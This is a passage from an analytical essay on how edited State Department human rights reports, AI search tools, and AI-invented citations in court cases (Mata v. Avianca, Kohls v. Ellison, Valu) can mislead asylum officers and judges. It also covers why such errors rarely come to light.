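An asylum officer or judge may have relied on these reports for years, and a search tool may give the State Department a fixed, high reliability score. A hypothetical calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 50% chance that police in some country commit serious abuses. Under the old editing, the department would have written "no credible reports" 5% of the time if police committed such abuses and 80% of the time if they did not. Reading that phrase then lowers the officer's estimate of the probability of abuse to about 6%.

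Suppose that, under the new editing, the department writes those words about a friendly government 60% of the time if there are abuses and 90% of the time if there are none. The probability then falls only to 40%. On these assumptions, an officer who still trusted the department as before would think the danger about a seventh as likely as it really was, although the words and the publisher are the same.

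The missing topics can also mislead officers. If an officer asks about unfair trials and the tool finds nothing in the newest edition, it might report that the State Department identified no problems. But the department no longer has a section on the subject, so the omission is almost no evidence that trials are fair. A tool that favours recent documents would also rank the new edition above the old one, which did cover fair trials.

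The El Salvador chapter would be a good test of a search tool. A question about "credible reports of human rights abuses" uses nearly the same words as the reassuring sentence in the summary, so that sentence would probably rank above the details on killings and deaths in prison. A tool that retrieved the whole chapter could show the contradiction. If it also retrieved the previous edition, it could show that the assessment had changed even though no change in the country was described.

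It could also compare other sources. The El Salvador chapter of Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026*, which covers 2025, describes mass arbitrary detention, enforced disappearances and torture under the same state of exception. Like the State Department's report, it acknowledges that gang violence has fallen markedly. Human Rights Watch is an advocacy organisation and the two reports cover different years, so neither settles whether the other is right. But an officer who saw both would know there was a serious disagreement to look into.

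ACCORD's staff noticed the problem quickly. The day after the reports came out, they published *USDOS publishes annual report on human rights for 2024* (2025) on ecoi.net, and the post now lists articles on how this edition differs from earlier ones. But the post and the country chapters are separate pages, so software that retrieves a paragraph on El Salvador may miss the warning, just as analysts in 2002 could find the fabricator's report without the notice about him.

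A tool should therefore describe each edition separately, including who edited it and what it no longer covers. Judges have a similar difficulty with precedent, because a court that called the reports authoritative was presumably thinking of the editions it had seen. The reports have also improved in the past. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics found the first ones, in the 1970s, thin and lacking in objectivity, and many observers came to trust them only later. In 2018 the department's own inspectors found that the responsible bureau had generally effective procedures for producing the reports. The department has since closed most of that bureau's offices, so their finding is weak evidence about the current reports.

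### Invented evidence in legal proceedings

AI can also cite documents that don't exist. Judges have seen this mostly in lawyers' citations of earlier cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm after they relied on decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Many similar cases have followed, some of them in immigration law. An invented country report would mislead a judge about the danger to the applicant rather than about the law.

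In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a case about a Minnesota law against election deepfakes, an expert on misinformation gave evidence in a written statement that cited academic articles that did not exist. He explained that GPT-4o had generated the references while he was drafting. Nobody had done the simple check of looking up the articles before he signed. In January 2025 the judge excluded the whole statement, even though the expert stood by his opinions.

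In an Australian immigration case from the same month, *Valu v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs (No 2)*, a lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare written arguments that cited non-existent cases and attributed quotations to the decision under appeal that were not in it. The judge had that decision to hand, so the false quotations were easy to catch. A false quotation from a 200-page country report would be harder to notice.

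The British country note on Colombia is closer to the woman's situation. It is an official document that asylum officers use for country evidence, and it cites three sources that ChatGPT seems to have invented. But an academic found them while reviewing the note, not while examining anyone's claim, so the case does not show that an applicant was refused protection because of them.

Invented country evidence is probably harder to detect than invented case law. Legal databases are fairly complete, so a lawyer who can't find a decision has good reason to think it doesn't exist. But no catalogue lists every report by every local NGO, and many real reports disappear when a website closes. The other side may also lack the time or money to check the sources, and an applicant without a lawyer is unlikely to check the footnotes of a government note.

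Misdescribed sources may be a bigger problem than invented ones, as they were in the benchmark of biomedical citations. A judge would therefore have to read the report on the police unit, not just check that it exists.

### Why cases can't show how often errors happen

Governments only set up commissions to explain intelligence reports that were wrong. The inquiries into Curveball took place because the United States and Britain had gone to war and investigators could then search Iraq, where they found no laboratories. Most background facts are never checked this way. If an officer wrongly concludes that the capital's police protect the woman's minority, the woman may be sent home, and the officer may never learn what happened to her.

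The cases that come to light are not typical. Journalists compared the State Department's chapters on El Salvador and Israel within hours, but there are about 200 chapters, and a small change to a less prominent one could easily go unnoticed. The links in the Colombia note mentioned ChatGPT, which gave its reviewer a clue. A more careful user would have removed those mentions, so the known cases may come disproportionately from careless people.

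Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The WMD Commission accepted that the first signs of trouble with Curveball suggested unstable behaviour more than dishonesty. Judging how much weight to give a hangover or an inconsistent story requires knowing how often honest sources have them too. The commission could not establish how often, because it examined sources who had misled the agencies and not those who had seemed unreliable but told the truth.
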